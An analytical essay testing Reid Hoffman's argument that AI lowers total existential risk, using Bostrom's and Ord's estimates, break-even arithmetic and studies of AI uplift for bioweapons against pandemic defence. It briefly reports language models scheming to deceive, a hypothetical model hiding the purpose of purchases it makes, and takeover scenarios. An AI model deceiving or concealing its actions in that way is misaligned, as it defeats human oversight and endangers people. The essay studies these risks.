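# Does AI lower total existential risk? Reid Hoffman's argument and its critics

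## 2014 to 2020: how Bostrom and Ord weighed AI against other existential risks

Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn and co-author of *Superagency* (2025), argues that people should judge AI by its effect on total existential risk. He says AI adds some risk of its own but reduces the risks from pandemics, climate change and asteroids by more.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The second part covers outcomes that people would survive, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a worldwide tyranny that nobody can overthrow. A war that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors could rebuild. Total existential risk is the probability that an existential catastrophe happens from any cause within a stated period. Hoffman says AI lowers this total.

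Two Oxford philosophers weighed AI against other existential risks before Hoffman did. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asked whether it would be better for a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, to arrive early or late. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord assigned rough probabilities to AI and the other risks.

### State risks and transition risks

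A state risk lasts as long as humanity stays in a certain condition, so the total risk grows with time. Asteroid impact is the standard example. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that if nobody learns to deflect asteroids, one of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk comes from passing from one condition to another. Bostrom calls it "step risk" and compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

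If a state risk is 1 in 1,000 every year, the chance of catastrophe within *n* years is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 1 per cent over 10 years, 9.5 per cent over 100 and 63 per cent over 1,000. Humanity runs the risk of a transition only once. A transition that carries a 10 per cent risk is equally dangerous next year or in a thousand years, unless something in the meantime makes it safer or more dangerous.

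Some cases involve both a state risk and a transition risk. Suppose that completing the transition ends the state risk, and that a century of preparation would cut the transition risk from 10 per cent to 5. Going ahead now carries a 10 per cent risk, while waiting carries about 14 per cent, because the century of exposure adds more risk than the preparation removes. But if the state risk is only 1 in 100,000 a year, the century adds just 0.1 per cent, and waiting brings the total down to about 5 per cent. The transition is equally dangerous in both cases, so whether to wait depends on the size of the state risk and on how much safer the extra time makes the transition.

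### Bostrom on order and speed

Bostrom takes up this choice in chapter 14 of his book. He thinks that creating a superintelligence would carry a substantial existential risk, but that a well-made one would remove many others. It could deploy countermeasures against asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, or help humanity settle space, so that no disaster on one planet could wipe it out. It would make fewer mistakes than people do with dangerous new technologies. If it became what he calls a singleton, a single agency with the final say over world affairs, it could also end wars, technology races and other failures of coordination. These benefits depend on keeping the superintelligence from acting against human interests, and they would arrive only after the dangerous transition is over.

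Bostrom regards the natural risks as small over the timescales that matter, so he says the argument for hastening superintelligence mainly supports developing it before other dangerous technologies. His main example is advanced nanotechnology, the ability to build things with molecular precision, and he also names synthetic biology. In an invented example, nanotechnology carries a 5 per cent risk and superintelligence 10 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the total risk is 14.5 per cent. If superintelligence comes first and then neutralises the risk from nanotechnology, the total is about 10 per cent. There could therefore be a case for hastening superintelligence even if it were the riskiest technology of all.

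Two of his endnotes qualify this. In one, he concedes that the opposite order might be better, since a lesser challenge could force humanity to build stronger institutions before it meets the greater one. In the other, he says that hurrying superintelligence helps against other transition risks only if it changes the order in which the technologies arrive. There is no gain if AI and synthetic biology both arrive ten years early. This second point complicates any argument that AI will save us from engineered pathogens, because AI can also speed up the biology that makes them possible.

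The arguments for haste also depend on superintelligence being equally risky whenever it comes. Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt this. Researchers had only recently begun to study how to control such a system, and a few more decades of work could make a great difference. International cooperation and the general standard of reasoning might improve too. In his view, the extra time matters only because it lets people make more progress before they need it. The control problem mostly requires foresight and theoretical insight, so cleverer people might make the same progress faster.

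He then imagines a lever that speeds up or slows down the large-scale development of civilisation. State risks are a reason to speed up if humanity has a realistic chance of reaching a safer era. Transition risks are usually a reason to allow time for preparation. To choose between speeding up and slowing down, he explicitly assumes that an existential catastrophe would be very unlikely within, say, a decade if technology stayed at its current level. A ten-year delay would then add little state risk and might make the later transitions much safer.

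In 2014 Bostrom leaned towards superintelligence arriving later. He judged faster progress in computer hardware undesirable, for example, because it would bring superintelligence closer. He called that conclusion tentative and said very large risks from other sources could overturn it. It also holds only from what he calls the impersonal perspective, which counts future people equally with people alive now. If only the interests of existing people matter, he thought faster arrival was better, since almost all of them will otherwise be dead within a century and a successful superintelligence might greatly extend their lives. He returned to timing in a 2026 paper.

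### The Great Filter objection

The reasoning here depends mostly on the assumption of low state risk, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. *Superintelligence 27* (2015), a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, reports Kenzi Amodei's version of an argument against that assumption, which starts from the fact that we have seen no sign of alien civilizations.

Astronomers can detect roughly 10²² stars but have found no sign around any of them of a civilisation that has spread through space. At least one step on the path from a star to such a civilisation must therefore be one that almost nothing gets past. This unknown step is called the Great Filter. It may lie behind us, for example if life hardly ever begins. If it lies ahead, humanity will probably fail to get past it too.

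Amodei also argues that the obstacle is unlikely to be a runaway AI of the kind Bostrom describes, because an AI that used the universe for its own ends would be just as visible as the civilisation that built it. And if a successful superintelligence keeps its creators fairly safe, the danger has to come earlier. AI would then deserve less worry than it gets, and the hazards that could strike before it would deserve more, especially those nobody has thought of.

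Commenters in the *Superintelligence 27* discussion made some good replies. An AI might destroy its makers and then stay at home, in which case the empty sky is no evidence about it. Even combined, the known risks also look much too weak to stop nearly every civilisation, which one commenter took as a sign that the filter is behind us. The step that places the filter ahead of us relies on a disputed way of reasoning from one's own existence. Bostrom notes that Great Filter arguments can depend on the "self-indication assumption", the rule that your existence alone is a reason to favour theories with more observers, in proportion to their number. He had published an argument against that rule.

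Even if the objection is right, it offers only limited support for Hoffman. It gives no particular reason to fear asteroids or climate change. And a filter that stops practically every civilisation must also have stopped those that hurried towards superintelligence, so hurrying looks like a poor remedy.

### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice*, Ord gave his best guesses for the chance that each hazard would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. "Unaligned" AI is, roughly, AI whose goals do not match human values.

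| Source of risk | Ord's estimate | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 | 3.3 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 |
| Total existential risk | 1 in 6 | 17 |

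The total also includes risks not in the table. The largest is a group of other human-made risks, including nanotechnology and lasting dystopias, which Ord puts at 1 in 50.

The figures rest on very different kinds of evidence. The estimate for natural hazards is based on humanity's track record, as Ord explained in Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (2020), a podcast interview. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction had been 1 per cent in each of them, the chance of surviving this long would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 500 million. The true risk must be far lower, and Ord puts it at around 1 in 10,000 a century for all natural hazards together. Such a low risk also makes it harder to read the Great Filter as a warning about an ancient natural danger.

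No such record exists for AI. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he reached his 10 per cent by multiplying two judgements, a 50 per cent chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20 per cent chance that humanity then loses control of its future. His figure for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times his figure for natural ones, mainly because a weapons programme or a doomsday cult might be trying to kill as many people as possible. Evolution, by contrast, favours germs that spread, and killing the host often hinders that.

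In another interview, Ord told Andy Fitch that numbers like these are evidential probabilities. They express what the best available evidence supports, with some conjecture, because nobody can repeat the century a thousand times and count how often a catastrophe occurs. He warns in the book that the estimates show only the right order of magnitude, and that each could easily be three times higher or lower.

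*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a commentary connected with the research group Convergence Analysis, finds even that margin, a factor of three, surprisingly narrow for such a subject. Even so, it puts AI anywhere from about 3 to 30 per cent and engineered pandemics from about 1 to 10 per cent, so the two ranges overlap and the order of the top risks is uncertain. The commentary also objects that Ord never states exactly which failures count as unaligned AI. An AI that seizes power clearly counts, but the 1 in 10 may or may not include someone using an obedient AI to seize power.

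*Critical review of The Precipice* raises a more basic objection, that AI and engineered pandemics pose far less risk than Ord contends. If that is right, most of the identified risk in his total disappears.

The table is also hard to use as a test of Hoffman's claim because it doesn't show what the risk would be in a world without AI. Ord was estimating risk in the future he actually expected, which included AI and the efforts he thought humanity would make to protect itself. His figure for pandemics therefore already includes whatever help or harm he expected AI to bring.

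Listing the hazards in separate rows also hides how one can worsen another. Ord told Fitch that ruling out war between great powers might remove a tenth of all existential risk, and that climate change matters more for the strain it puts on international relations than for any direct threat to human survival. An AI that improved or worsened relations between powerful states would change several of these risks at once.

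Natural risks tend to be state risks and human-made ones transition risks, so *State vs. step risk* infers from the large human-made share in these numbers that most existential risk comes from transitions. The match is loose, though, since Bostrom himself counts nuclear war as a state risk, which lasts as long as no authority stands above the world's governments. Engineered pandemics seem to be a mixture. The technology arrives once, but after that somebody could misuse it in any year, so the risk accumulates. The more of Ord's 1 in 30 comes from this accumulating risk, the more danger a delay adds, and the less plausible Bostrom's assumption of low state risk becomes. Ord's estimate for asteroids, the textbook state risk, is far too small to have the same effect.

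### Ord's later revisions

In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), Ord reviewed four of the risks and said which way they were heading. He gave no new figures because the old ones were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and he thought none had "moved that far".

Climate risk had fallen. Emissions were no longer following the worst of the standard scenarios, and scientists had narrowed the likely range of warming if carbon dioxide doubles from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made extreme outcomes less probable. Nuclear risk was higher because Russia had invaded Ukraine and the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in 2026.

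Ord thought progress on pandemic risk was mixed. Several Covid vaccines had been ready within a year, when experts had expected the first to take at least a couple of years, but he was disappointed by how little governments had spent on preparing for the next outbreak. He saw AI as a danger because it was speeding up biology, which leaves less time to anticipate new risks, and because language models could make it easier for malicious people to learn how to engineer a pathogen.

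His verdict on AI itself was also mixed. The systems that had worried him while he was writing the book were game-playing agents, trained to win without learning anything about human values. He found language models more encouraging because they had been trained on a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong and were not inherently agents. He also welcomed governments' sudden interest in AI, but the new race between the largest technology companies worried him.

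The reassurance about agents did not last long. In the November 2025 podcast episode *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, Ord discussed how reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, had produced language models that pursue goals and sometimes scheme to deceive.

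## 2023 to 2025: Hoffman's argument and what it would have to show

Hoffman argued for building AI quickly before he argued that AI lowers total existential risk. In *Reid Hoffman on the Possibilities of AI* (Conversations with Tyler, May 2023), he told the economist Tyler Cowen that acceleration was part of being safer and that the "slow down" narrative was itself dangerous. They discussed the dangers of bomb-making and cyberattacks, but not extinction.

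A month later he gave three reasons for speed on Spencer Greenberg's podcast Clearer Thinking, in the episode *Is AI development moving too fast or not fast enough?* (2023). He said that every month of delay keeps AI medical assistants and tutors from billions of people who lack doctors and good schools. He also said that larger language models had so far turned out easier to align, or make behave as people want. Finally, he argued that the leading companies cared about safety, so a pause would help rivals who cared less. He didn't compare AI with pandemics, climate change or asteroids.

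Hoffman compared the risks in January 2025, while promoting *Superagency*. In Marketplace's *“Superagency” explores how AI can enhance human potential to new heights* (2025), he called killer robots that arise by accident a "very remote possibility" and contrasted them with pandemics far worse than Covid-19. He said only AI works fast enough to detect such a disease, analyse it and produce vaccines and cures. By this reasoning, people who hold AI back for fear of robots also raise the chance of an existential pandemic.

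Hoffman gave the fullest version of his argument in Tech Stuff (2025), a podcast episode from 9 April. He said he couldn't guarantee that nobody will ever build a killer robot, and he accepted that AI is a new existential risk. But he described existential risk as "a portfolio" that already includes nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. He said AI was the only way he could think of to fight large pandemics, natural or man-made, and would probably be central to spotting dangerous asteroids in time to act. He concluded that "our existential risk overall goes down", but added that people should still try to make the robot risk as small as possible.

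*The only defense against existential risk is AI*, a page of notes paraphrasing a video interview from the same spring, reports that Hoffman added climate change to the risks AI could reduce. According to the notes, he also granted that AI might make biological weapons easier to create, but pointed out that people can already create them without it.

It is less clear whether *Superagency* makes the comparison. Hoffman told Tech Stuff that the book was partly meant to get people to be smart about the whole portfolio of risks. But Shortform, which publishes book summaries, describes the book's main warning as the danger that democratic societies will withdraw from AI development and leave it to less benevolent powers. That warning concerns who controls AI, and it could be true whether AI raises or lowers total risk.

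Hoffman has a large financial stake in AI. He co-founded Inflection AI and the drug-discovery company Manas AI, and he is an investor in OpenAI and Anthropic and a longtime Microsoft board member, according to Masters of Scale's *Reid Hoffman says the AI race is not a cage match* and his Marketplace interview. When Tech Stuff raised his self-interest, he answered that he invests in AI because of what he believes about it, and that writing books is a poor way to make money.

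### The argument in steps

Put together from these interviews, the argument runs:

1. People should judge AI by its effect on total existential risk, not by the risk it adds on its own.
2. AI adds some existential risk.
3. AI also reduces other existential risks, above all the risk from pandemics.
4. The reduction is larger than the addition.
5. Therefore AI lowers total existential risk.

The first premise is sound as far as existential risk goes, and Bostrom's example of superintelligence and nanotechnology relies on the same idea. Both sides accept the second. Most of the dispute is about the fourth, where Hoffman gives examples of how AI could help but doesn't estimate how much. Even if AI is the only defence against a terrible pandemic, we would still need to know how likely the pandemic is and how often the defence would work.

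Hoffman's imagined opponent is also easy to answer, because he has them demand a guarantee that AI will never cause a catastrophe. Nobody can guarantee that of any technology, so the demand would rule out almost everything. A critic who puts the risk from AI at 10 per cent wants to know whether AI lowers other risks by more than 10 percentage points, which is a different question from whether AI is guaranteed to be safe.

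Hoffman uses this conclusion to reject calls to stop, pause or slow down AI development, but that requires another premise. Even if AI lowers total existential risk, it could lower it further if it came later, after more safety work. Bostrom raised the same question of timing.

### The break-even AI risk

The fourth premise can be turned into a condition with three quantities, all measured over the same period:

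- *r* is the total risk from everything else in a world without AI.
- *f* is the share of that risk that AI removes.
- *a* is the risk that AI adds.

Without AI, humanity's chance of getting through the period is 1 − *r*. With AI, it has to survive AI itself, with a chance of 1 − *a*, and also whatever is left of the other risks, with a chance of 1 − (1 − *f*)*r*. If the two are independent, the chance of surviving both is their product. So AI lowers the total if

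(1 − *a*)(1 − (1 − *f*)*r*) > 1 − *r*

which rearranges to

*a* < *fr* / (1 − (1 − *f*)*r*)

The right-hand side is the break-even AI risk, the most risk AI could add without leaving humanity worse off. When the risks are small, the denominator is close to 1, so the condition is roughly that AI must add less risk than it removes.

Ord's estimates supply a value for *r*. Leaving out AI, his figures for the separate hazards add up to just under 9 per cent. (Subtracting his 10 per cent for AI from his total of 17 would leave only 7, but he rounded the total and meant all the figures as rough.)

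If AI removed all of this risk, the break-even AI risk would be 9 per cent. If it removed half, the figure would be 0.045 / 0.955, or about 4.7 per cent. The same calculation also works in the other direction:

| Risk that AI adds | Share of other risks it must remove to break even |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 3% | 31% |
| 5% | 53% |
| 9% | 100% |
| 10% | No share is enough |

Ord estimates the existential risk from AI at 10 per cent. On his figures, Hoffman's claim is false even if AI eliminates every other danger. But Ord's margin of error allows for an AI risk a third as large, in which case AI would have to remove only about a third of the remaining risk for Hoffman's claim to be true.

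A third is still a lot, because Hoffman's examples don't cover the whole 9 per cent. Pandemics, climate change and asteroids together account for about 3.4 of those 9 percentage points. An AI that eliminated only those risks would have a break-even risk of 3.6 per cent. If it halved the pandemic risk and changed nothing else, the figure would be 1.8 per cent.

Nearly all of that comes from engineered pandemics. An AI that ended the risks from climate change and asteroids but did nothing about disease could add only about 0.11 per cent, or 1 in 900. So asteroids are a poor example for Hoffman to use, even if AI becomes very good at finding them.

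More than half of the 9 per cent comes from risks that nobody has foreseen and from the mixed group that includes nanotechnology and lasting dystopias. A well-behaved superintelligence might deal with these too, as Bostrom hoped. But AI could just as well help a dictatorship last forever, and it is hard to estimate how much anything will reduce a risk that nobody has foreseen.

### What the formula leaves out

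The share *f* has to be a net figure. Suppose AI doubles the number of attempts to release an engineered pathogen, and AI-based defences stop half of them. The risk is then unchanged, so *f* is zero for that hazard. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, *f* is negative, and AI raises the risk from that hazard. Any extra attacks must count only once, either against *f* or as part of *a*.

The formula also treats the AI risk and the remaining risks as independent, which they probably aren't. Hostile, badly governed great powers would be more likely to mishandle both AI and pathogens. Some AI catastrophes would then happen in worlds that would have been lost anyway, so they would add less to the total risk. This overlap helps Hoffman's argument. With *f* at one half, the break-even AI risk is 4.7 per cent if the dangers are independent, but it rises towards 9 per cent as the overlap grows.

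The length of the period can matter even more. Hoffman doesn't specify one in the Tech Stuff comparison, while Ord's figures are for a century. If the 9 per cent risk from other causes is spread evenly over the century, it comes to only about 0.9 per cent a decade, so over ten years even an AI that removed all of it could improve the chance of survival by no more than about 0.9 percentage points. Over a thousand years at the same rate, the other risks would add up to 61 per cent. If the AI risk comes from a transition that people face only once, a 10 per cent risk would then be worth taking as long as AI removed 7 per cent of the other risks.

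So a long horizon favours Hoffman and a short one favours his critics, especially if the danger from AI comes before its benefits. But the thousand-year figure deserves little weight, because it assumes that people without AI would not make themselves any safer in ten centuries.

The formula also needs the risk in a world without AI, which Ord's table doesn't give. Suppose his estimates already include AI's help, and the other risks would have totalled 12 per cent without it. AI would then have removed a quarter of that risk, and its break-even risk would be 3.3 per cent. If AI could remove more than 81 per cent of the 12, total risk would fall even with a 10 per cent AI risk. But Ord may instead have raised his pandemic estimate because he expected AI to help attackers. In that case, the risk without AI is below 9 per cent, and AI has less of it to remove. The 9 per cent limit is therefore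 much less certain than the arithmetic makes it look.

### How much risk does AI add?

Some people who work on AI still give estimates at or above that limit. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the risk that AI causes human extinction above 10 per cent, according to *Reid Hoffman*, a profile on the interview site CEOInterviews.AI. His estimate for all existential catastrophes should be at least as high, because extinction is only one kind. Like Ord's estimate, his is a personal judgement. But if *r* is 9 per cent, anyone who accepts Hubinger's estimate has to reject Hoffman's conclusion.

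Hoffman thinks the risk is much lower, but offers reasons rather than a figure. One is that AI amplifies what people can do. In 20VC's *Reid Hoffman* (2024), a podcast interview, he said he worried much less about robots than about Vladimir Putin using AI, and he also named terrorists, criminals and rogue states. This may well be the more pressing danger, but the argument mostly moves risk from loss of control to misuse, which does not make *a* small. If a terrorist uses an obedient AI to build a pathogen that ends civilisation, AI has still added to existential risk.

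He also doubts that AI will become powerful enough to take over. At an event in January 2025, recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?*, he said it was "not at all clear" that people would ever reach superintelligence. He told Tech Stuff that even by 2050 AI was unlikely to be as far above humans as humans are above ants. In 2023 he had described several less frightening outcomes to Clearer Thinking. Current methods might stop improving, or they might produce "savants", brilliant at some tasks and poor at others. An AI that grew up among people might even see itself as one of them. He thought *The Terminator* was persuasive because people love stories, which is no evidence that it will come true.

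This is his best reason, and it fits the rest of his argument, because designing vaccines and finding asteroids may not require a machine that outthinks humanity at everything. If AI becomes good enough to stop pandemics but never good enough to escape control, *f* could be large while *a* stays small. But the argument then depends on a forecast about where progress will stop, and Hoffman told Tech Stuff that anyone who claims to know what AI will be like in five years is "nuts". The savant he was describing in 2023 was GPT-4, and far more capable models have since replaced it.

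Even a small doubt about the forecast matters. If there is a one in five chance that AI becomes powerful enough to take over, and a one in four chance that it then takes over, the risk of a takeover is 5 per cent. AI would have to remove more than half of all the other risk to offset this.

Liedtke (2025), in *Reid Hoffman says AI could ultimately benefit the human experience*, asked Hoffman about pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton who regard AI as a threat to humanity. Hoffman said that he compares many risks with that of driving to the airport and doesn't worry much about those of a similar size. He said that a much bigger, perhaps existential, risk is a reason to put more energy into steering. This is sensible advice about how to act on an estimate of the risk, but it doesn't include an estimate.

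### Greenberg's objections

Greenberg questioned two of these reassurances in 2023, before Hoffman made the total-risk comparison in the 2025 interviews. Greenberg was responding to the case for speed, but both objections concern the size of *a*.

He began with the claim that larger models are easier to align. Even if they are, he said, alignment failures become more dangerous as models become more capable. A slightly misaligned chatbot might give somebody a napalm recipe that is already on the internet. A more capable one might help the person find ingredients for a bomb and fix mistakes in building it. An even more capable one, connected to online accounts, might order everything itself and hide what it was for.

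Hoffman called this a great point. He said his main worry about AI was that it would amplify bad actors, and proposed more safety training. He also wanted companies to keep powerful models on their own servers, where they can log users' requests, instead of releasing them for anyone to modify. Greenberg replied that freely available models would trail the leading companies' models by perhaps a year. Hoffman agreed, and said that people would to some degree have to live with it. He suggested keeping the best models ahead and using them for defence, for example to recognise phishing messages and warn recipients.

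Greenberg's objection therefore still largely holds. Hoffman had evidence that failures were becoming rarer, but he didn't show that their frequency was falling faster than their harm was growing. A defence that is a year ahead may also be enough against phishing, where victims can recover and companies can learn from each attack, but an existential catastrophe would leave no chance to recover and try again.

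Greenberg's other objection was that people differ on how much danger is acceptable. One person might accept a 10 per cent chance that humanity destroys itself by building something more intelligent than itself, while another would ask who would board a plane with a 10 per cent chance of crashing.

Hoffman did not defend the 10 per cent. He said somebody would build the technology anyway, because some people don't believe in the risk, some accept it and some care more about beating their rivals. So he thought the best response was to support the builders who worry about safety and keep them in front. If he is right, staying out doesn't bring *a* down to zero. But his argument then depends on whether the careful builders make AI safer than their rivals would, by enough to make up for any speed they add to the race. AI's benefits for pandemics and asteroids are no longer part of it.

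Greenberg doubted that the people building AI were very careful. He said that people who are extremely worried about AI think nobody should be building it, so those who do build it are less worried almost by definition. Hoffman answered that many of the people who spoke loudest about safety were building AI themselves, and that some of them had what he called messiah complexes. He preferred to work with people who asked others about their concerns and turned the answers into safety measures.

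He also told a loosely remembered story in which physicists warned Harry Truman of a 1 per cent chance that the atomic bomb would melt the Earth's crust. Hoffman said he would not have taken that risk if he had believed the number. By his 2025 reasoning, a 1 per cent risk from AI could be worth taking because AI, unlike the bomb in the story, might remove more than a tenth of the other risks.

His later argument also gives him a better reply to the aeroplane objection than the one he gave Greenberg. A nervous passenger can stay at home in almost complete safety, but on Ord's figures humanity faces a 9 per cent risk even if it stays on the ground. A plane with a 3 per cent chance of crashing would be worth boarding if it halved that risk, but one with a 10 per cent chance of crashing would not be, even if it eliminated the risk entirely.

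## What AI does to the risks from pandemics, climate change and asteroids

Engineered pandemics are the largest named risk on Ord's list apart from AI, so Hoffman's claim depends mostly on how AI affects them. AI helps people who design vaccines but could also help people who want to start an outbreak.

### Defending against pandemics

The clearest gains from AI so far are in protein design. In 2022, about one in a thousand proteins designed to bind to a target worked when researchers tested them. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that about half did by 2025. Researchers now waste less laboratory time on failed designs, so a small team can attempt projects that used to need a large one.

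AI also speeds up the modelling of epidemics. *EpidemIQs* (2025) describes a team of AI agents that completes a modelling study in under half an hour, compared with at least 38.4 hours for a human expert. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) uses language models to predict how people would change their social contacts during the Covid-19 wave of autumn 2020. This improved forecasts of hospital admissions up to four weeks ahead, but the forecasts still went wrong when governments tightened restrictions after the forecast date. The models' training data may also have included information about that wave, which would not be available for a new disease.

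Earlier detection would help only if somebody acted on it. On 30 December 2019, an automated system called HealthMap sent an alert about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, about half an hour before a more detailed one from ProMED, a network run by people. Governments then took weeks to respond.

Vaccines show the same problem. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the design of their Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised it on 18 December. Trials and manufacturing filled most of those eleven months, so an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved about two days. Distribution took even longer. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any Covid-19 vaccine. AI could shorten parts of this process, perhaps by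 picking candidates that are less likely to fail, but volunteers would still have to take the vaccine and doctors would have to wait for the results.

Current agents also have trouble deciding what to try next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, and compared their choice of next step with the laboratory's. The best two met about 40% of the criteria. They were good at interpreting earlier experiments, and their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. The laboratory's choice may not always have been the best one, but the results don't suggest that AI can already run the search for a cure by itself.

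### Helping attackers

The AI abilities that help a vaccine researcher can also help someone make a weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work.

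The evidence on how much this helps beginners is less clear. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage in a real laboratory. In that study, 153 novices had eight weeks to work through tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with both AI and the internet completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet.

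With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI also tended to get further before failing.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give another reason not to be reassured. They re-examined the trial's records and found that many people had failed because the AI gave them bad advice at a planning stage. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having passed that stage, but only 29 really had. Twelve of them succeeded at the practical work that followed, so the success rate there may have been as high as 41 per cent, not 21. The 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back, so although the trial is decent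 evidence about the summer of 2025, it is rather poor evidence about the end of 2026.

For existential risk, being able to invent a worse pathogen probably matters more than being able to copy a known one, since humanity has survived every disease it has met so far. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of its best model, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. The company did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, though it was not certain.

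The next version did not cross that line either. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic's decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but complains that the company should make clear what result would have counted as crossing the line. In one of Anthropic's exercises, no team using a model has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Turner (2026) reports in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* that OpenAI asked two pandemic experts to test GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards, and that they found it weak at combining known ideas into new threats.

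General-purpose chatbots are only part of the danger. Scientists have already used AI to produce novel viruses, and Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, sees this as a reason to build several layers of defence now. Kaelber thinks AI tools cannot yet invent a virus from scratch but do let moderately skilled people make existing ones more dangerous. Anyone who tried would still need materials and equipment from the biology supply chain.

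### The balance between attack and defence

The best available forecasts cover only part of this balance. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They asked how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' median answers:

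| Scenario | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

A rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent is fivefold, so defences would have to stop four out of five of these epidemics just to return the risk to its original level. Even in the scenario with safeguards, the risk ends up a third above the baseline. If the existential risk from engineered pandemics also rose by a third, Ord's estimate would go from 3.3 to 4.4 per cent. AI would then have added about a percentage point of risk in the area where Hoffman's argument most depends on AI reducing it.

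These figures leave out much of Hoffman's case, because the safeguards in the survey restrict access to dangerous help but don't include AI-designed vaccines or faster detection. A forecast that also counted those benefits would be far more useful, and could be lower than 0.3 per cent.

The experts may also have read too much into the troubleshooting test. Most of those surveyed did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, their answers implied that the risk was then 1.5 per cent. But Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters for a separate study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and found that they had overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of the AI group in the 2025 trial would complete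 the core tasks, but only 5 per cent did. After seeing the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They said they would raise it to 0.7 per cent if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

An epidemic that kills 100,000 people falls far short of an existential catastrophe. At 0.3 per cent a year, about 0.3 such epidemics would happen in a century. For Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 to be right, about one in nine of them would have to destroy humanity's future, which seems far too many given that Covid-19 killed millions without coming close. Either the yearly risk will grow a great deal, which Ord may well have expected, or his figure is too high. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the 169 participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament also disagreed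 with his ranking, with both experts and generalists rating biology less likely than AI or nuclear war to cause human extinction. If they are right, AI has less biological risk to remove, which weakens Hoffman's argument even if AI turns out to favour defence.

It is also unclear how well the safeguards work in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering. In September 2026, however, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). The filters also don't cover freely downloadable models, which the UK AI Security Institute put only four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

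Safeguards also take away some of the benefit. In August 2026 Fable 5 still passed requests about virology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that this made Fable 5 unusable for professional drug development. To address this, Anthropic lets vetted organisations use the less restricted Mythos, as described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If the vetting works, defenders get better tools than attackers, which is what Hoffman wants.

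Hoffman's argument gets more support from Kaelber, who expects AI biology tools to produce cures before they cause harm. Kaelber thinks the main near-term defence against AI-assisted attacks is the ability to counter known viruses. Societies can prepare for those in advance. Preventing an existential catastrophe is also easier than preventing deaths, since it may be enough to protect the people who keep food, power and medicine going. In that case, slow distribution is less of an obstacle.

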